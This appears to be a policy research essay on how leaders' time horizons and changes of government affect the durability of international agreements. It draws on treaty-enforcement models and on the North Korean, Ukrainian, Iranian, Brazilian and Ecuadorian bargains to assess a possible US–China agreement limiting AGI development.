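A treaty binds a successor only if breaking it is costly. Harstad and Kessler assume that if one member cheats, there is some chance that all the others give up their extra effort too. Using a 50% chance, a discount factor of 0.9 and an ε/γ of 0.1, their formulas give these maximum sizes:

| β | Largest treaty that countries would join | Largest treaty that they would keep |
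|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 12 | None |

Some present bias helps sustain the treaty, because a government that breaks it can no longer use it to constrain later governments. Too much makes the treaty unsustainable, because the gains from cheating are immediate and the government gives little weight to later punishment. No treaty of this kind can survive if β is below 1/δ − 1, or 0.11 with these numbers. Such extreme bias is probably rare. With the earlier formula, even a β of 0.2 requires a party that has no chance of returning to power and values money five times as much in office as out of it.

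If the harm is fully global, a two-country treaty is possible with the same numbers when β is 0.75, but not when it is 0.95. The US and China might do better, because each would almost certainly respond if it caught the other cheating. If retaliation were certain, any β above 0.11 would be enough.

A government could try to bind its successors with an ordinary law instead of a treaty. Harstad and Kessler explain that this is weaker because a successor who breaks a purely domestic commitment can forgive itself and start again, while foreign governments have their own reasons to respond to a broken treaty. If domestic laws could bind successors, governments would no longer need a treaty for this purpose, and the extra members would disappear from the model.

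A secure autocrat has a β close to 1, so he gains little from this kind of treaty. If Xi cares about his legacy, he might still want to bind his successor, but while he expects to stay in office, the agreement would mostly restrict Xi himself.

### Agreements that depend on the next election

Some leaders may prefer an agreement that only their own party would keep. In *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, Battaglini and Harstad (2016) try to explain why governments sign so many environmental treaties without effective monitoring or penalties.

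Suppose that complying with an AI agreement would cost a pro-restraint party 10, the median voter 20 and a pro-racing party 30, each by their own reckoning. A country that breaks the agreement faces a sanction. The size of the sanction decides who would comply, and so whom the median voter prefers:

| Sanction | Who would comply in office | Whom the median voter prefers on this issue |
|---|---|---|
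| 15 | Only the pro-restraint party | The pro-racing party, since the voter would rather take the sanction |
| 25 | Only the pro-restraint party | The pro-restraint party, since the voter would rather comply |
| 35 | Both parties | Neither |

A pro-restraint government can improve its chance of re-election by negotiating a sanction of 25, and a pro-racing government can do the same with a sanction of 15. A sanction of 35 would secure the agreement but take the issue out of the election. An incumbent who cares enough about staying in office will always negotiate a treaty that the country may break.

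Such treaties also promise too much. The government knows that its rivals would only partly comply, so it raises the target to compensate.

Battaglini and Harstad see this pattern in the Kyoto Protocol. In 1997, American negotiators were aiming to return emissions to their 1990 level until Vice President Al Gore pushed for a 7% cut, which the Senate was very unlikely to approve. Gore was planning to run for president in 2000 and, according to an official who took part, expected climate policy to win votes. The plan to ratify was abandoned after George W. Bush won. Canada's Liberal government promised a 6% cut and ratified the treaty, but the Conservatives who took office in 2006 largely ignored it, and Canada withdrew in 2011.

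Turnover sometimes had the opposite effect. Conservative governments in Australia and New Zealand negotiated their countries' Kyoto commitments, and Labour governments later ratified them.

These cases show that a change of government can decide a treaty's fate. They are weaker evidence that leaders design treaties with this in mind, since Gore may simply have wanted deeper cuts and hoped the Senate would change its mind. Battaglini and Harstad studied 31 environmental treaties and 151 countries between 1976 and 2001, and found that democracies were more likely to sign within five years. That fits their theory, but it also fits Harstad and Kessler's, in which democracies sign to bind their successors.

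The two theories have opposite implications for AI. A president who fears the opposition would want penalties severe enough to make a successor from that party comply, while one who wants to campaign on the issue would prefer milder ones. The other country could therefore learn something about the president's motives from which penalties the president accepts. If China were negotiating with a pro-restraint president before an election, it should ask whether the sanction would also deter the president's opponents, because one that deterred only the president would secure restraint only until the next inauguration.

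### Leaders who expect to stay

Blake (2013, *Thinking Ahead*) argues that a government's time horizon affects how tightly it is willing to bind itself in investment treaties. Strict commitments reassure foreign investors but leave the government less freedom to change policy. A government that expects to stay in power reserves more freedom because it will have to live with those limits for years, while one that expects to leave soon passes most of the burden on to its successors.

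The same reasoning suggests that a secure ruler would ask for an AI agreement with more exceptions, shorter commitments and an easier way out. An outgoing president might accept strict terms more readily. The strictest agreements could then come from the leaders with the least time left to carry them out, and their successors would decide whether to comply.

But a long horizon can make a state more willing to accept restraint. As the earlier prices showed, a secure leader who thinks AGI does more harm than good wants restraint more than an insecure leader with the same view. The secure leader might accept a strict ban on AGI but insist on freedom to pursue less dangerous systems.

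### Whose horizon shapes the terms?

A new leader who is more or less patient than the last may change the balance of power in later talks. *Time horizons and multilateral enforcement in international cooperation* (2004) argues that the effect of patience depends on what the states are bargaining over.

If one state's use of a good leaves less for the others, as with fish in a shared sea, the agreement tends to favour the least patient states, presumably because they can credibly threaten to take what they want now. *Rewarding Impatience* (Blaydes, 2004) similarly concludes that impatience can be a source of bargaining strength in OPEC, the oil exporters' group. If everyone can enjoy the good without using it up, the agreement tends to reflect the interests of the more patient states.

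The 2004 article also asks whether members can shut a cheater out. If they can, they can punish it by withholding the good. If they can't, the agreement is harder to enforce:

| What states share | Possible AI example | Whose interests the agreement reflects | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good that nobody uses up, but members can withhold | Access to a safe, advanced model | More patient states | Stronger |
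| A good that nobody uses up or can withhold | Lower risk of a global catastrophe | More patient states | Weaker |
| A good that states use up and can't withhold | A safe total amount of AI training, if there is one | Less patient states | Weaker |

The AI examples are inferences, and a single agreement could include all three. Suppose the US and China agreed to limit their total AI training and divided the allowance between them. If an insecure leader then took over in one country, that leader could demand a larger share by threatening to exceed the limit. The new leader would have less leverage if the agreement's main benefit were access to a jointly run model, because the other country could cut off that access. Adding benefits that members can withhold would therefore make an agreement easier to enforce after a change of leader.

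### Binding a successor by law

Treaties are easy to write, but most let members leave. The Outer Space Treaty, for example, requires only a year's notice. Scher and colleagues propose a ban on superintelligence with no end date, but it too would let members leave with 12 months' notice. In the United States, domestic legislation would add another barrier, because a new president would need Congress to repeal it. That barrier is low if the president's party controls Congress. It would be even lower in China, where the party leadership removed the presidential term limit when it became an obstacle.

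*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the closest precedent for an AI treaty may be START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which had detailed technical limits and inspections. The Soviet Union collapsed within months of signing, but Russia took over its obligations, so the treaty survived a far larger political change than an election.

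A later treaty, New START, nearly lapsed in early 2021. Turnover helped to save it, because Joe Biden agreed to a five-year extension within weeks of becoming president. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, accusing the United States of breaking the terms, although Vladimir Putin had also been president when Russia agreed to the extension. A country can abandon a treaty without changing leaders, and a rule against leaving the treaty early wouldn't have stopped Putin.

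### Binding a successor by payment

Payments that continue after the handover give the new leader a reason to keep the agreement, but mainly if that leader is secure enough in office to value the later payments. The donor would also have to raise the payments as AGI got closer, which would give the new leader a reason to threaten to leave the agreement to get even more.

Governments can also bind their successors by making restraint cheaper. Harstad suggests that a government worried about its forest could buy satellites to monitor it, which would make it easier for later governments to enforce the rules. For AI, a government could pay for inspection equipment, or for ways to use permitted systems that bring in some of the income AGI would have provided. A successor would then have less to gain by leaving the agreement, even if nobody was paying for restraint.

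But each government would rather leave this cost to the next one. Harstad finds that a government can partly get around this problem by investing in research that makes monitoring equipment cheaper for its successor to buy.

### Binding a successor by dismantling capacity

A new leader can't use chips that no longer exist. START worked partly this way. Its members destroyed missiles and launchers, so later leaders inherited smaller arsenals whatever they thought of the treaty. A state could similarly destroy or export its largest clusters of AI chips, or the machines that make advanced chips.

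Dismantling delays the benefits of breaking the agreement, so it has the greatest effect on leaders who discount heavily. These are the insecure successors whom later payments fail to persuade. If rebuilding took three years, a secure successor would value the gains from AGI at 79% of what they would be worth without the delay, and an insecure one at 50%. A president who couldn't rebuild before leaving office might see no point in starting.

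Dismantling chips would also be a large sacrifice for the leader who signs, because the chips run useful services and support jobs, and a leader insecure in office cares mainly about these immediate benefits. A state that dismantled its chips alone could not respond if its rival cheated, so both would have to do it together and under inspection. As algorithms improve, a successor would need fewer chips and could rebuild faster.

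Scher and colleagues would let states keep monitored chips while they belong to the agreement. A state that left would have to hand over its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable, with the remaining members supervising. This is meant to reduce the need for other countries to act against a state that leaves. The researchers acknowledge that the requirement goes beyond the withdrawal terms they found in past treaties.

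A new leader who wanted to build AGI could refuse to hand over the chips. Scher and colleagues therefore mention kill switches that would let the US and China permanently disable each other's clusters. Plan A similarly includes the option of putting new data centres in third countries, where a rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory.

Kill switches would let the signer keep the economic benefits of the chips while preventing a successor from using them in an AI race. But a rival could threaten to use the switches in an unrelated dispute, and hackers might trigger them. A successor planning to leave the agreement would also have good reason to look for a way to disable the switches before giving notice.

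## What do past bargains show about horizons and the timing of payment?

Over the past three decades, several states have accepted or asked for payment for giving up a nuclear programme, a forest or an oilfield. If leaders discount the future in line with the survival formula, insecure ones should want their money early, and benefits due years later should do little to keep their successors to the bargain. A change of leader on the paying side should do as much damage to the bargain as one on the receiving side. Five well-known bargains support the last of these predictions most clearly.

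This is how long each leader turned out to have left in office when the bargain began:

| Bargain | Leader giving something up | Paying leader | Last major benefit due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, January 1994 | Kravchuk, 6 months | Clinton, 7 years; Yeltsin, 6 years | 1996, plus security promises with no end date |
| North Korea, October 1994 | Kim Jong Il, 17 years | Clinton, 6 years | 2003 |
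| Brazil, September 2008 | Lula, 2 years | Stoltenberg, 5 years | 2015 |
| Ecuador, August 2010 | Correa, 7 years | No major donor | About 2023 |
| Iran, July 2015 | Rouhani, 6 years | Obama, 18 months | 2023 |

Obama and Lula knew when their terms would end, but the others could only guess. Kim, whom many foreigners expected to fall, lasted longest.

### North Korea: oil soon, reactors later

Kim Jong Il took charge of North Korea when his father died in July 1994. Three months later, on 21 October, his negotiators signed a nuclear agreement with the United States in Geneva. North Korea's economy had shrunk by about a fifth in five years.

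The *Agreed Framework* (1994) gave North Korea one month to freeze its reactors and related facilities, which could produce plutonium for bombs. In return, it would start receiving heavy fuel oil within three months, rising to 500,000 tons a year. It would also get two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for weapons, with a target date of 2003. North Korea did not have to finish dismantling its old facilities until the new reactors were complete.

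Kim therefore got some of the benefits quickly and could delay the concession that would be hardest to reverse. In the Los Angeles Times' *Economic Respite for N. Korea Seen in Nuclear Accord* (1994), one official said that the delay might matter to the leadership internally. Experts expected the oil to raise the fuel available to North Korean factories by about 25%.

But the reactors made up most of the package. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S.-North Korean Nuclear Agreement* conservatively estimated their cost at $4.5 billion, with South Korea paying the largest part. A full year's oil cost roughly $50 million at mid-1990s prices. The insecure leader from the earlier examples, with an effective discount rate of 23% a year and no legacy weight, would value a benefit nine years away at about 12.6% of its face value. On those figures, the reactors were worth about $570 million to such a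 leader, three times as much as nine years of oil discounted at the same rate. Their cost may overstate their value to Kim, because North Korea's power grid was too weak to carry their output, but the deal still mainly offered a delayed benefit rather than quick money.

#### Did Washington expect to pay?

A payer who thinks the other government will soon collapse can promise distant benefits cheaply. If US officials had thought North Korea's government had an even chance of falling before 2003, they would have expected the reactors they had promised to cost half as much, and they would have had a reason to build them slowly.

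Some Americans did expect North Korea's regime to collapse. *North Korea's Collapse?* (Wampler, 2006) includes the declassified report of a CIA panel that met in 1997. Most of the panel's members doubted that the regime could last beyond 2002, a year before the reactors were due.

But that panel met three years after the signing, when hunger had made the outlook much worse. In April 1996, a briefing for Clinton had reported no serious near-term threat to the regime. A State Department memorandum that December described how the United States and South Korea had worked together to prevent a sudden collapse, because one would be dangerous and expensive. Some officials may have hoped never to deliver the reactors, but these papers don't show that the negotiators planned on that.

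#### How the deal broke down

Less than three weeks after the signing, Clinton's Republican opponents won control of Congress. Many of them thought he had given in to blackmail. In Frontline's *Examining the Lessons of the 1994 U.S.-North Korea Deal*, former defence secretary William Perry says Congress would never have accepted a peace agreement or full diplomatic relations, so the administration didn't press for either. The chief US negotiator, Robert Gallucci, says both sides nevertheless kept the main material promises, since North Korea froze its plutonium programme and the oil generally arrived.

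Payment didn't always arrive on time. The Center for American Progress attributes the slow oil deliveries to funding shortages and the reactor delays partly to poor relations between the two Koreas. Those relations improved after Kim Dae-jung became South Korea's president in 1998, so one change of leader on the paying side helped.

George W. Bush's arrival in 2001 had the opposite effect. He declined to continue Clinton's separate missile negotiations, a decision that the Arms Control Association's *Bush's Deferral of Missile Negotiations With North Korea* called a blunder. But the oil deliveries continued for almost two more years, stopping in November 2002 after American officials confronted North Korea about a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*, North Korea announced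 in December that it would restart the frozen facilities and in January that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

At the signing, the reactors were nine years away. Eight years later, Kim was still waiting, and they were nearly as far off as before. The Arms Control Association expected the first one no earlier than 2008, and the Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that the project was generally expected to take until well beyond 2010.

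That may have weakened his reasons to comply, but it can't fully explain the uranium programme. Thomas Hubbard, then US ambassador in Seoul, told Frontline that the work might have begun as early as 1995, before most of the delays. Kim may have been protecting himself in case the other side didn't deliver, or he may never have intended to give up nuclear weapons. Either way, Kim broke an agreement he had signed himself.

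### Ukraine: a bargain that outlived its signer

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, the third-largest arsenal in the world. President Leonid Kravchuk agreed to give them up in a statement he signed with Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin on 14 January 1994. Ukraine's economy was collapsing, and Kravchuk had already had to accept an early election, which he lost that July.

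The *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) matched deliveries with payments. Within ten months, Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads, and Russia would send Ukraine nuclear fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. The United States promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling weapons and advanced Russia $60 million to start the exchange. Officials valued Ukraine's share of the uranium at about $1 billion, according to the Deseret News' *3-way pact sets stage for Ukraine disarmament*.

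Other promises stayed secret. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer 2011) describes private letters in which Russia agreed to compensate Ukraine for the smaller warheads Russia had removed in 1992, and Ukraine agreed to hand over all its warheads by 1 June 1996. The two countries later settled on cancelling $400–520 million of Ukrainian debt. Kravchuk's government kept the 1996 date out of the public text because parliament might have objected to giving up the warheads so quickly. Kravchuk told parliament about the American money, the fuel and the security promises ten days after the signing, in his *Letter of President L. Kravchuk to Speaker of the Verkhovna Rada*, but left out the date.

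Kravchuk was insecure in office, so he had good reason to advertise the benefits and hide the deadline. He also got some rewards before the election. Clinton visited Kyiv in January and received him in Washington in March, when the United States was planning $700 million in assistance, and the Russian fuel began arriving by April. The American money came more slowly, and Woehrel (1994), in *Ukraine's Uncertain Future and U.S. Policy*, reports that Kravchuk's successor, Leonid Kuchma, complained after the election that little of the disarmament aid had arrived.

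Kravchuk probably didn't lose his job because of disarmament. One opposition politician said he had "shamefully surrendered", and he briefly left the race amid such attacks and the economic crisis, The Independent reported. But the strongly nationalist regions of western Ukraine gave him around 90% of their votes in the second round. He lost in the east and south, where voters were angry about the economy and wanted closer ties with Russia.

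#### Why Kuchma kept the agreement

Kuchma could have repudiated the statement, since it wasn't a treaty, but he continued the warhead shipments. Ukraine had sent 300 by the end of July 1994, well ahead of schedule.

Kuchma did bargain over the next step, joining the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons. This required a vote in parliament, and at first he said he wouldn't press for one. He changed his mind after Vice President Al Gore and other US officials visited in August and promised to speed up the aid. Parliament approved the treaty in November, and days later Clinton announced $200 million in assistance for 1995. The last warheads left Ukraine the day before the secret deadline.

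Contrary to the prediction, benefits still to come therefore helped keep a successor in the agreement. Pifer's account suggests why they were enough. Many of the warheads and missiles would reach the end of their working lives by the late 1990s, and replacing the Soviet facilities that maintained them would have cost billions of dollars. Keeping the weapons would also have isolated Ukraine from the West. Kuchma, who had run a missile factory, probably understood how little he would gain by breaking the agreement.

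#### The promise with no end date

The last thing Ukraine received in return was a promise about its security. In Budapest in December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain pledged to respect its borders. American officials insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" could imply a duty to defend Ukraine, and they avoided a treaty because the Senate would have had to approve it.

Yeltsin made Russia's promise, and Vladimir Putin broke it by seizing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of Ukraine in 2022. By then Ukraine had no warheads to withhold. In December 2024, its foreign ministry said the Budapest document had failed to provide adequate security (Polskie Radio, *Ukraine rejects any alternatives to full NATO membership*, 2024).

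Nobody can know whether a different successor to Yeltsin would have kept the promise. Russian politicians were already claiming the Crimean port of Sevastopol in the 1990s. But a promise with no end date depends on every later leader of the country that makes it, while Ukraine had given up its leverage within two and a half years.

### Iran: a new president on the paying side

The Iran nuclear deal of 14 July 2015 is the clearest example of how a change of leaders on the side rewarding restraint can damage a bargain. Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100, and to keep only a small stock of enriched uranium. The main limits would last ten to fifteen years. In return, the United States, the European Union and the United Nations would lift sanctions.

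Most of the exchange happened quickly. Iran removed the centrifuges and shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, and the main sanctions relief followed on 16 January 2016. Iran could sell its oil freely again and regained access to frozen money. The US Treasury estimated that Iran could use about $50 billion of it. Iran's economy grew by more than 12% in the following year.

The timing suited President Hassan Rouhani, who had won election in 2013 promising relief from sanctions and faced re-election in May 2017, which he won. But Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, who had held his post since 1989 and faced no election, also publicly demanded that sanctions end immediately. Both men had reason to doubt that the United States would keep sanctions lifted. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran in a public letter that the next president could cancel the deal. Iran's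 demand for early relief is therefore poor evidence that its leaders felt insecure in office.

The slower benefits depended on Obama's successors. US law required the president to renew the sanctions waivers every few months, so the deal needed each president's continued support. Donald Trump renewed the waivers several times, then withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within its main limits. By then, Iran Air had received three of the roughly 100 airliners it had ordered from Airbus. Iran's oil exports fell by more than half within about a year.

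Rouhani and Khamenei were still in office, and Iran stayed within the limits for another year. It began to exceed them in July 2019, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade.

Trump objected that the deal's limits expired too soon and that it ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad. But Obama had thought the same terms were good enough, and the election mattered because it replaced him with a president who disagreed.

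Obama's short horizon may have made the expiry dates easier to accept, since every major limit would outlast his presidency and a later president would have to deal with replacing them. But Iran might have refused anything longer, which would also explain the dates.

The withdrawal made the next agreement harder to reach. When Joe Biden tried to restore the deal in 2021, Iran asked him to guarantee that no later president would withdraw, which he couldn't do. The talks also stalled over unexplained traces of uranium and American sanctions on Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and by late 2022 they had failed.

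### Brazil: payment after the results

Norway paid Brazil for limiting deforestation after Brazil had done it. In September 2008, Norway promised up to $1 billion by 2015 if Brazil kept Amazon deforestation below its recent average. Brazil calculated the carbon emissions it had avoided and valued them at $5 a tonne, and Norway then donated to the Amazon Fund, which Brazil's development bank ran. By 2018, Norway had given about $1.2 billion.

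President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had a little over two years left in office and couldn't run for a third consecutive term. A leader who cared only about that time would have had reason to ask for cash at the start. But Lula was very popular and hoped his party would govern after him, as it did. He had also begun protecting the forest before Norway offered to pay, and yearly clearing had already fallen from about 27,800 square kilometres in 2004 to 12,900 in 2008. Norway's money rewarded and supported this policy but probably didn't cause it.

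Lula's successor, Dilma Rousseff, kept the arrangement, and clearing fell to about 4,600 square kilometres in 2012. It then rose to 7,500 by 2018, under Rousseff and Michel Temer, and Norway reduced its payments. After Jair Bolsonaro became president in 2019, his government dissolved the committees that ran the fund. Norway held back about $33 million that August. Clearing reached 13,000 square kilometres in 2021.

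Future payments did not visibly restrain Bolsonaro. The sums were tiny compared with Brazil's economy, and they paid for environmental projects he didn't value. Many of the farmers and miners who supported him also wanted to use the land. This fits Harstad's point that a payment has to appeal to the party most tempted to clear the forest.

But the arrangement recovered when Lula returned to office in January 2023 and immediately reopened the fund. It still held about $600 million from the earlier donations, so he could spend without waiting for a new agreement. By 2024, clearing had fallen to about 6,300 square kilometres.

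Norway changed governments in 2013 and 2021, and both new governments supported the payments. The policy had supporters on both sides of Norwegian politics, unlike the Iran deal in the United States.

### Ecuador: an offer that almost nobody accepted

In 2007, Ecuador's new president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil under the Yasuní rainforest, roughly a fifth of the country's reserves. He asked the rest of the world for half the income Ecuador would lose. In August 2010, Ecuador set up a trust fund with the United Nations to collect $3.6 billion over 13 years.

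Correa had good reason to feel insecure in office at first, because protests or coups had removed three elected presidents in the decade before he took office. Donors had reason to worry too, because they were being asked to pay for a promise that many later presidents would have to keep. Ecuador tried to reassure them with certificates entitling them to a refund if anyone drilled.

Turnover on the paying side hurt the plan before it had properly started. Germany's parliament had backed it in 2008, and officials had discussed giving about €50 million a year. After the 2009 election, a new development minister, Dirk Niebel, refused to contribute. He worried that other countries would also ask for money to leave their oil in the ground. That objection would have been reasonable under any government.

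By August 2013, the fund had received only about $13 million, and Correa cancelled the plan. He had won re-election by a wide margin six months earlier and was more secure than when he made the offer, so fear of losing power is a poor explanation for his decision. The oil also didn't start to flow until 2016, less than a year before he left office. Correa wanted money for public spending, and hardly anyone had paid him to hold off drilling.

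In an August 2023 referendum, about 59% of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop drilling in the area, with no foreign payment on offer. The government, which had to balance the budget, missed the court's one-year deadline for shutting the wells and said it would need until 2029.

### How the predictions fared

These histories only weakly support the idea that insecure leaders take early payment. Kim and Kravchuk both received something within months, but so did Khamenei, who was secure in office. Lula agreed to be paid after delivering, even though he had little time left in office. The recipient's trust in the payer seems to explain the timing at least as well as how long the recipient expected to stay in office.

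Future payments can keep a successor in an agreement if they are large compared with what that successor would gain by leaving. Kuchma and Bolsonaro both inherited working agreements, and only Bolsonaro abandoned his. Kuchma would have gained an expensive, ageing arsenal by leaving, while Bolsonaro's supporters gained land. Future payments can also fail to keep the original signer in an agreement, as they did with Kim.

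New leaders on the paying side ended the Iran deal, broke the promise to Ukraine and withdrew German support from Yasuní. Among recipients, Bolsonaro was the only new leader who clearly undid a bargain that was still working. These cases aren't enough to show that payers are less reliable in general, but they give a recipient good reason to study the payer's politics.

Some payments easily survived changes of government. American money for securing and destroying former Soviet weapons had consistent support through leadership changes in both countries, according to Russia Matters. It paid to destroy missiles that had been aimed at the United States, and both American parties wanted them destroyed. A recipient can often tell beforehand whether a payment has such support, as Iran could from the senators' letter.

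None of the three nuclear bargains went to the US Senate as a treaty. Ratification might have helped, but it would have been no guarantee, because Trump also left a treaty on intermediate-range missiles that the Senate had approved by 93 votes to 5.

Five famous cases can't establish how often any of this happens. Historians remember bargains that failed dramatically, and there is no record of offers that leaders considered but never made. If very insecure leaders rarely reach an agreement at all, the cases leave out the leaders who matter most to the theory. The United States was a payer in three of the five, and its presidents change often and disagree sharply. The cases also differ in too many ways to separate the effect of a leader's horizon from the effects of military threats, sanctions or ideology. They are better evidence that these things can happen than of how much a shorter horizon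 changes the price.

### Why AI would be a harder bargain

The sums in these bargains were small compared with what AGI might be worth. Ukraine's uranium was worth about $1 billion, and Iran could use about $50 billion of its frozen money. If AGI raised American output by only 10%, the gain would be about $3 trillion a year, which a payer could hardly match in cash.

The value of AGI is also much less certain. Ecuador could estimate how many barrels it was leaving in the ground, and Ukraine knew how many warheads it had. Two governments might disagree about AGI's value by a factor of a hundred, and about whether it would be a benefit at all. A new leader could therefore reject an agreement because they view the technology differently from the signer, even if both have the same horizon.

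Ukraine's warheads became less useful each year that Kuchma kept the agreement, whereas the temptation to build AGI would probably grow. A payment that satisfied the leader who signed an AI agreement could be far too small for the next one.

The North Korean agreement froze the plutonium facilities, which inspectors could watch, while North Korea worked on uranium elsewhere. Inspectors who monitored large training runs could similarly miss progress that a state made through better algorithms or improvements to existing models. A recipient would have a strong reason to keep such a programme in reserve if it doubted that the payer's next government would honour the deal.

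In all five cases, one side gave up money or political advantages but could keep its own weapons, forests and oil. In a US–China agreement, each country would mainly offer its own restraint in exchange for the other's. A new president who left the agreement would take away what the other country was receiving and restart the race on the same day. Iran waited a year after the American withdrawal before it exceeded the limits, but a country that feared its rival would reach superintelligence first might respond within a week.
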